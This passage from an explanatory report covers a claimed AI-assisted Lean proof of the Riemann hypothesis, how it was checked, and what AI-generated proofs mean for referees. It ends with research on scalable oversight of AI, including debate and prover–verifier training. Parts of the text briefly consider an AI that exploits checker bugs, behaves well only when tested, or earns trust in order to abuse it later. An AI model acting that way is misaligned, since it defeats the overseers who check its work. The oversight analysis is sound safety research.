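Even raising the share to 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because exceptions could remain. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, yet they make up 0% of whole numbers in the long run. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

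### Alpöge's six weeks with Claude

Alpöge's announcement was a four-page note with a timeline compiled by Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. The timeline starts on 6 October with a construction from a large release by OpenAI that day, which Alpöge recognised as related to Stepanov's method, an older technique. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he tried several approaches before concentrating on the distribution of primes on 20 October. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods. The next day's entry reads "GRH", short for the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

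Alpöge, a number theorist, had been preparing to work on the problem since he was a student. By his account, he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler problem, and he found the setting where they might work for the real one. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him, and in his words it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used.

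Outsiders can't check this division of credit. Anthropic has not said which version of Claude Alpöge used, and the only evidence is his recollections and Claude's own summary. In August, Claude missed the main goal when Sumner, a non-mathematician, directed it. This suggests that expert guidance mattered, but the model may simply have improved by November. OpenAI ran agents on every open Millennium problem in September but did not announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert work using Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

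The publication date raised suspicions because Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Mint (2026) reports, citing the Associated Press, that Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei after the breakthrough on 15 November to ask whether he could announce it. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". He took sole responsibility for not waiting longer.

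### The idea in outline

People have not yet checked any complete written account of the proof, so any summary of its ideas is provisional. Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's method, which Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove an easier counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. That counterpart concerns arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. On a clock with p hours, where p is a large prime, an equation such as y² = x³ + x has about p solutions, and the counterpart is that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p.

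Stepanov's method puts an upper bound on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at x = 2, which counts as three. If the degree-1,000 polynomial has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. A higher multiplicity for the same degree gives a better bound.

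A polynomial's derivatives reveal the multiplicity of its zeros. At a triple zero, for example, the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, which is the obstacle for the original hypothesis, but divisibility can partly replace them. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰, which is about a million, must be zero if its absolute value is less than 2²⁰. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this kind of conflict between high divisibility and limited size as one of the proof's central ideas.

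The other main ingredient is the theta lift. A theta function is a sum such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the square numbers. Such functions have unexpected symmetries, and a theta lift uses them to turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. According to Alpöge, each lift has the same effect as one more degree of multiplicity, so the proof chains many lifts together. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, a step Alpöge expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For primes up to a trillion, that would be about a million lifts.

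### Checking 17 million lines

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Even Michael Atiyah, a Fields Medal winner, announced what he called a simple proof in 2018 (The Irish Times, *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?*), but other mathematicians never accepted it.

Alpöge's proof was much easier to check because it was in Lean. Eight days before he published it, Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any machine-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in their joint statement of 21 November:

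| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own version, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

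There is little doubt that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is faithful. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they helped build the theory it relies on. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function itself has none there. No article accompanied the proof, so Lean's approval could not mislead anyone about one, as it might with Navier–Stokes.

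Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his checks. According to HeadTopics' report on the log, the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the exported proof in under 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, at first reached its step limit on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

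Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also scanned the source files for hidden assumptions, and nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

An AI model could in theory exploit a bug in a checker, but one of the checkers used, con-ron, comes with a formal proof meant to rule this out, as does con-leche. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The communities also ran their checks on an exported file with no executable code, in case the original code was malicious.

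Some press reports that nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the result are out of date. On 20 November, Freedom Bunker wrote that no outside mathematician had vouched for it, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) described it as not independently verified, but the joint statement came out the next day. Experts think the proof has held up, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026), despite a physics graduate student's widely circulated claim to have refuted it.

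### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of the original proof turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge said the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion.

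ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers mapping the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting unused parts would have shortened the code by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Sernau's method was to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplify it and then package it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation, with people giving direction and advice. Rubinstein's tests of the compact edition finished the next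 day, and all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it.

The original length is therefore a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is. At one line per second, a person could read the compact edition in 21 hours, compared with six months for the original, though reading code that fast is not the same as following the argument. ITHome reported that no mathematician had read even the compact edition in full.

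### Explaining the proof to people

Rubinstein has also begun to explain the argument in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version of his guide, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The guide explains the structure of the argument, but it is not yet a proof that a person could check.

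Root.cz describes two far longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems wrote much of the text, and nobody has independently reviewed either account in full. Lean can't certify these texts, so anyone learning the proof from them also has to check the explanation.

The proof seems to draw on an unusually wide range of mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terence Tao, who saw in it much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. Tao also ranked the three AI-assisted results that Alpöge helped announce that day by how "digested" they were. He placed this proof last because it existed only in Lean.

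On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three published theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that the axioms state those theorems correctly. If the extension holds, the method already works on new problems, and extending a method this way is one of the things that understanding a proof makes possible. But if machines did most of the work, the extension would not show that people understand the method.

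### Whether Alpöge should have waited

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, disagreed on his blog (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*) and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In Calegari's view, Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could not exist without an author who understood it, which is no longer true.

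Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf so others can read it. He later agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted he didn't know how to judge the achievement. He concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin."

One of Calegari's readers pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof is many thousands of pages long and no single person understands all of it. The comparison is limited because specialists wrote and understood each part of that proof, whereas no one had to understand any part of the Lean code before Alpöge published it.

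Conrad's objection is weaker because others could test the result within a day instead of having to take it on trust. The people now simplifying and explaining it could not have started without the code. But Alpöge did leave a great deal of work to others, while he and Anthropic received most of the attention.

Philosophers raised a different objection. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that the proof gives people no insight, and makes the same complaint about OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes. The Lean proof is still much better evidence for the hypothesis than anything mathematicians had before. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they gain less from the certainty than they hope to gain from the proof's ideas. Tao said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or an unsuspected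 connection (quoted in Understanding AI). Hector Pasten thinks a proof people understood could act as "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, but nobody can yet say whether this one will.

### Masullo's manuscript and the Clay prize

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, that aims to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil published it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems in it with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

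Calegari thought Vakil should not have posted the draft, because a post from the president of the American Mathematical Society implied an endorsement and encouraged the press to write about a battle between humans and machines. He doubts that the draft will succeed, but acknowledges that he could be wrong. He also gives little weight to the AI-generated objections, since ChatGPT often presents easily fixable errors as serious. Whether the draft succeeds has no bearing on whether Alpöge's proof is correct, but if the draft succeeds, it will show that a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI at about the same time.

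The Clay Institute still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules are the same as for Navier–Stokes. A code archive on a personal website probably does not count as publication, so the two-year wait after publication may not have begun.

### The forecasts

Almost nobody had expected a proof so soon. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz warns that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, people with strong prediction records,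 gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

A forecast of 10% is not badly wrong just because the event happened, but Claude's forecast of 0.05% is harder to excuse. It gave that figure when asked how likely such an effort was to succeed within a window of about 40 days, and it called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". After reviewing the error, Claude concluded that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that somebody already had a proof.

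These missed forecasts matter more than one about an arbitrary theorem would. A company that solves many open problems may have chosen the ones easiest for a machine. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't explain the Riemann proof, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously capable AI. Whether the proof is such a sign depends on how well the same abilities carry over to other work.

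Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Within about a week of the announcement, the odds on a prediction market rose from 5% to more than 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

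## How the cases compare

The seven cases differ widely in how long the results took to check, what people contributed, and how well anyone can explain the results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, while a corrected count of the A-Lab's compounds took more than two years.

| Case | What the system found | What people contributed | What checked it | How long the check took | Present standing | Can anyone explain it? |
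|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Shapes of over 260 million proteins | Decades of measured structures, design of the network | Blind test, X-ray data | Months to years for each measured structure | Reliable for most single proteins, though most predictions remain untested | The shapes, but not why proteins fold into them |
| GNoME and the A-Lab | 380,000 crystals predicted to be stable; 36 compounds made | Stability test, choice of targets, re-analysis by hand | Simulation, X-ray scattering | 17 days of experiments, then over two years of dispute | Little left of the A-Lab's claim to novelty; most of GNoME's list untested | Yes |
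| Drugs, hypotheses and enzymes | Antibiotics that work in mice, a lung drug, an enzyme system in phages | Screening data, choice of hits, most laboratory work | Cell cultures, mice, one small trial | Days in a dish; 12 weeks in patients, about six years into the project | No proven drug; priority for the enzymes disputed | Partly |
| AlphaEvolve | 4×4 matrix multiplication in 48 steps, other records | Evaluator, first program, expert hints | Evaluator | Often seconds | Correct, with small practical value outside Google | Often, after people simplified the result |
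| Erdős problems and the October release | Unit distance counterexample; 372 families of results | Choice of at least some problems, shorter proofs | Expert reading, Lean for some | Five weeks until a complete Lean proof of the counterexample | Counterexample accepted; much of the release unread | The counterexample, yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Blowup under a smooth force | Choice of problems, sharing of ideas between agents | Lean | 17 hours, including translation | "Apparently settled", under review at Clay | In outline |
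| Riemann hypothesis | Proof, including the version for Dirichlet L-functions | Alpöge's choice of approach | Lean and independent kernels | One day | Certified; prize undecided | Not in full |

Results that were checked quickly have not always been understood early. Nobody can explain all of the Riemann proof, although any specialist can explain the A-Lab's compounds. In December the Clay Institute had still not decided about the prize for the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

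### Which results were beyond human capacity

Most of the results are new, which is the weakest of the four senses. The exceptions are the ten Erdős solutions that OpenAI had to withdraw in October 2025, most or all of the A-Lab's compounds, and probably the enzyme system that Claude's agents picked out.

It is much harder to show that no person could have found a result in reasonable time. AlphaFold is the clearest case, but only because of the number of structures it predicted. Even at one month per protein, measuring 260 million structures would take over 21 million years of laboratory work. Among the mathematical results, the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest claim, since able people had tried and failed for 167 years. But Alpöge chose the approach, and a repaired version of Masullo's draft would show that a person could do it. The unit distance counterexample has a weaker claim if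 Melanie Matchett Wood's judgement of it is right. For Navier–Stokes, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years working on forced blowups. AlphaEvolve's users thought people could have found most of its results, and nothing suggests that people couldn't have found the crystals or the drug candidates.

The third sense, that no person can check the result unaided, fits the original 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. It fits AlphaFold's and GNoME's collections only as wholes, since a laboratory can test any single entry. It doesn't fit AlphaEvolve's matrix method, which a patient person could check by working through 4,096 equations by hand.

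Mathematicians understand the unit distance proof well and the Navier–Stokes proof in outline. They don't yet understand the Riemann proof, so it is the only result that is plausibly beyond human capacity in all four senses. Two of those senses may soon no longer apply, because the compact edition is short enough for a person to read and Rubinstein and others are working on explanations.

### Why a flood of candidates needs a stricter check

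Suppose a system produces 10,000 candidates and 1% of them are right. A check that passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones lets through 95 of the 100 right candidates and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16% of what passes is right. If the check passed 0.1% of the wrong ones instead, about 10 would get through, and about 91% of what passes would be right.

The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the check, there is 1 right candidate for every 99 wrong ones. A right candidate is 19 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (95% against 5%), so among those that pass, there are 19 right candidates for every 99 wrong ones.

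The 16% results from the low share of right candidates, since 100 candidates with one right answer among them would give the same figure. But a high volume tends to come with a low share, because people stop selecting what to try when an attempt takes little effort, as when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 open Erdős problems. Volume also makes it harder for an expert to check every candidate that passes. An expert can go through the six that pass out of 100, but probably not the 590 that pass out of 10,000.

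Proof checkers are at the strict end of the scale. For a fixed statement, the chance that several independent kernels all accept a false proof is probably far below 0.1%. The main weakness is that the formal statement may not match the original claim. *Turing Agent* (2026), which describes a system for formalising research papers, therefore treats faithfulness to the original claim as a separate check. Most of Aletheia's correct solutions answered the wrong question, and a kernel given the same misreadings would have accepted them all.

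Simulations are harder to classify because their errors are correlated. Two independent checks that each pass 5% of wrong candidates would together pass only 0.25%, which would raise the share of passing candidates that are right in the example from 16% to 78%. If both checks make the same mistake, the second adds almost nothing. This happened at the A-Lab, where the energy calculations and the X-ray software both assumed ordered crystals.

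A single experiment often has a false-positive rate close to the 5% in the example. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. That convention works tolerably when scientists test a few ideas they have good reason to believe, but it works badly for thousands of machine-generated ideas unless someone repeats the experiments that succeed.

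Referees can be very good, but they are slow and uneven. Anthropic recounts that in 1993 several mathematicians had been checking Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for two months when one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it. Aletheia's poor record in checking its own work suggests that replacing referees with language models doesn't yet solve the problem.

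### The falling cost of formal proof

A kernel can check a proof strictly only after somebody has translated it into code, and until recently translation took too much work for ordinary papers. Spektrum reports that Scholze waited half a year for the Lean community's verdict on his theorem.

In 2026 the effort needed to formalise proofs fell within months. Six days after OpenAI announced the unit distance counterexample in May, the company Logical Intelligence had formalised the argument, assuming one deep theorem of number theory. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete version. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about half the size of Mathlib, which took nine years. Kevin Buzzard gives this account in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Terence Tao saw the same change in a number theory project he helps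 run, where AI systems were taking hours to do tasks that had taken skilled volunteers weeks, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026).

Buzzard's own habits changed too. On 11 July a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group of four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same kind of rule holds for group schemes, which generalise groups, and the counterexample was a group scheme of order 4 that breaks it. Buzzard refused to read the document and asked for Lean code instead. Four hours later he had 1,076 lines, and he confirmed in less than five minutes that they proved the right statement.

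Buzzard also describes a model catching an error that he had missed. He had asked two language models to write an exposition of some classic papers and had read the result himself. A tool from another company, Logos, then reported that one claim in it was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The mistake came from the language models, not the classic papers, so the episode doesn't show that AI systems can find errors throughout the published literature. The counterexample was more useful than a referee's doubt because Buzzard could check it and correct the text.

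Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, in August, was a much larger test. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, which maps every statement and what it depends on. An agent could pick an unproved statement, search for results it could reuse and post its own. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early.

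In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise offered encouragement and occasional advice on priorities. The paper's timeline shows that the agents repeatedly underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur that the proof needs, and they finished it that evening. The whole run took eleven days and about six billion output tokens, roughly a twentieth of the tokens OpenAI's agents later used on Navier–Stokes.

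The run can fairly be called "largely autonomous", but the agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. They proved the deep theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. Translating a new proof with gaps would be harder. Still, Buzzard expects such techniques to find errors in the existing literature and reduce referees' work.

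### The load on referees

AI has so far done more to burden referees than to help them. According to Tao, the first round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, produced more plausible solutions than either experts or software could readily check. In the second round, experts graded four systems' answers to ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one acceptable solution. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, so finding a plausible proof can cost less than paying a specialist for a few hours to judge it.

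Anyone can submit to the Erdős problems website, which had a backlog of nearly twenty claimed solutions awaiting assessment after GPT-5.5 was released in spring 2026. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at Stanford, Tao quotes a typical contributor, who said his draft had passed several AI checks but he had no time to verify it himself. Claimed solutions used to be rare enough that a volunteer would spend an hour assessing each one.

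Twenty is a small number, and it comes from a site that welcomes AI contributions. For journals, the evidence is mostly testimony. Tao (2026) predicts in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI-written papers will overwhelm a review system that relies on volunteers, even if they are correct and well written, but he gives no figures. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* makes the same complaint in general terms. The prediction is plausible, because refereeing was under strain before AI and a formal proof removes only part of the work. Referees must still judge whether a result matters and whether it gives proper credit to earlier work.

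### Proof digestion and illusions of understanding

Tao divides solving a problem into generating, verifying and digesting a proof. Digesting a proof means finding its main ideas, connecting them to earlier work and seeing what other questions they can answer. The three stages used to be about equally hard, and a person who spent months finding a proof had usually digested much of it along the way. AI systems have sped up the first two stages, so undigested proofs accumulate, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". He considers a proof finished once someone can give a talk about it and answer questions.

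AI-generated proofs can be hard to follow partly because of how they are written. One AI-generated solution to an Erdős problem proves a key lemma without mentioning that it is Mertens's theorem, a standard result. A human author would have cited the theorem, and the reader would have known that the new idea was elsewhere. Polishing the text may not help, because the awkward passages in a human proof often show where the difficulty was.

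Formal proofs have a similar defect. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with Mathlib. Intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Aryal also measured how much shorter a proof could be if each repeated piece appeared only once, and what share of that possible reduction had been achieved. The share was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib's. Part of this gap probably reflects editing, since Mathlib's maintainers polish code for reuse. But readers normally use the intermediate claims to follow the argument, and many of OpenAI's proofs are harder to follow because those claims are a poor guide.

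Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett described a less visible danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). An illusion of understanding is the belief that you understand something better than you do. Scientists may mistake a tool's accurate predictions for an explanation. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool can handle. They may also treat the tool as objective although it reflects the assumptions of its data and its makers.

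GNoME is a good example of the illusion of exploratory breadth, since its vast list left out disordered crystals. People fall for the illusion of explanatory depth if they mistake AlphaFold's predictions for a theory of folding. Messeri and Crockett argued that scientists can make these mistakes but did not measure how often they do, so it is unclear how common the mistakes are.

With the Riemann proof, the danger has been small so far because everyone involved admits they don't understand the proof. The danger will grow as AI-written explanations spread. Someone who reads a fluent account of over a thousand pages may feel they understand the proof, and Lean can't check whether they do.

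### Whether understanding can catch up

People can often check a single famous result quickly. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when one polynomial map can be reversed by another. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change' as AI*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it again in Isabelle by 21 July, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. On the same day Tao published what he called a digestion of it, listed in the feed archive TagTeam. For another counterexample two weeks later, he managed only "a partial digestion".

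AI systems may also help explain proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that a reader who sees the phrase "by standard arguments" could ask a model for a readable, machine-checked justification. This would help readers follow the steps, but it would help less with understanding why anyone would take them.

Mathematicians get credit for being first, so once a machine has proved a theorem, few people have a reason to spend a year finding a better proof. Tao wants the profession to give more credit for exposition and refereeing. He also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give an expert-level talk on it. Alpöge could not have given such a talk in November, so under this rule he would not have published, and nobody else could have started simplifying his proof. The rule makes more sense for obscure results, whose proofs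 few people would try to simplify.

Some uses of a theorem don't require understanding it. The results that depended on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, needed only a verified proof. But Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that proofs were always a by-product of mathematical work rather than its aim. If so, a large stock of unread proofs adds little to mathematics until people work through it.

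There are not enough people to work through all of it. If each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release needed nine mathematicians to explain it, as the unit distance proof did, that would take more than 3,300 assignments, most of them for specialists in narrow fields. The next release could arrive before that work was finished. People will probably understand the results they care about most and leave the rest verified but unread. Even that depends on training new experts, who have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI systems are now taking over.

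## Supervising research that people cannot easily judge

People who train AI systems shape a model largely by judging its work, so they can't put off understanding that work as safely as mathematicians can put off reading a verified theorem. In one common method, they compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If they can't tell a sound argument from a persuasive mistake, training rewards both, and it rewards the mistake more if it reads better.

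A mathematician who distrusts a company, its model and its motives can still check a formal proof by running the proof assistant's kernel, and accept the theorem if it passes. Most questions about AI safety cannot be settled this way. Suppose a company asks its best model whether the next one is safe to release, and the model produces a 200-page report of experiments as evidence that it is. Staff can repeat the experiments and check the arithmetic, but they still have to decide whether the tests resemble the situations the new model will face in use, and whether a model that behaves well only during tests would have passed them.

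*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls questions like these "fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear criteria for a good answer and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photo contains a bus, although it is hard to write down a rule for recognising one. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge such work better than they could unaided.

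### What a correct proof shows about the system that wrote it

A verified result is evidence of a system's ability, but hardly any evidence of its goals. OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes would be just as valid if the model that produced it were trying to earn trust that it meant to abuse later.

Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If a well-meaning system and an ill-meaning one would each deliver a valid proof 90% of the time, a valid proof does not change the odds that the system is well-meaning.

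A long record of correct answers has the same limitation if people could have checked every one of them. A system with bad aims would have little reason to cheat where it would be caught. Its record would be evidence about the answers people can't check only if the system couldn't distinguish them from the ones people can. The discoveries in the seven cases are therefore poor evidence about whether those systems have bad aims, though nothing here suggests that they do.

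### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The method is meant to let the judge check only the point on which the debaters finally disagree.

Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 52,310, and the other denies it. The first debater must state a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is wrong, and the second debater picks a half with a wrong subtotal. After ten splits, one number is left, and the judge can check it against the list.

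Few arguments outside mathematics split so cleanly. A debater may also build a long, persuasive argument whose flaw is too hard to find, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Theorists have designed newer forms of debate to reduce this problem.

The results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it slightly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related topics, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence of a real effect.

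The same project had mixed results when language models were the judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with letting the proposer argue alone. The score below gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions:

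| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, possibly chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, possibly chance |

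When debate helped, it was mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. For this to work, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked solutions much less often after the critic gave its opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead.

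Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough. But five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from the models' general ability. The scoring was possible because programs could check every answer, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to less clear-cut work.

Debate also depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this, since models persuaded judges most when they defended positions they already held. However, models arguing against their own beliefs could produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments, which might win over a judge who values polish. A 2025 comparison of four oversight games, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that debate worked best for a given gap in strength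 between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Prover–verifier training and weak-to-strong generalisation

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. A model called the prover solves problems with known answers, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Training rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In some versions, training also rewards a prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier practice with convincing mistakes. If this weaker model can check the final solutions, people should find them easier to check too.

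A prover trained this way may solve fewer problems than one trained only to be right, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by using two models. The first solves the problem and stays fixed, while the second learns to translate the first model's solution into a form the verifier can check. Solutions became easier to check without becoming less accurate, but the paper leaves a proper test with human readers to future work.

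The translation helps only if it is faithful to the original solution, much as the written Navier–Stokes proof helps readers only if it matches the Lean code. Prover–verifier training also needs problems whose answers the developers already know, so they have to hope that the model will still write clearly when nobody knows the answer.

Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on a similar hope, that a strong model may learn what its supervisor meant despite the supervisor's mistakes. Since no one can yet test this on models far more capable than people, researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor. They train the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They then train a large model on those labels and compare it with an identical model trained on correct answers.

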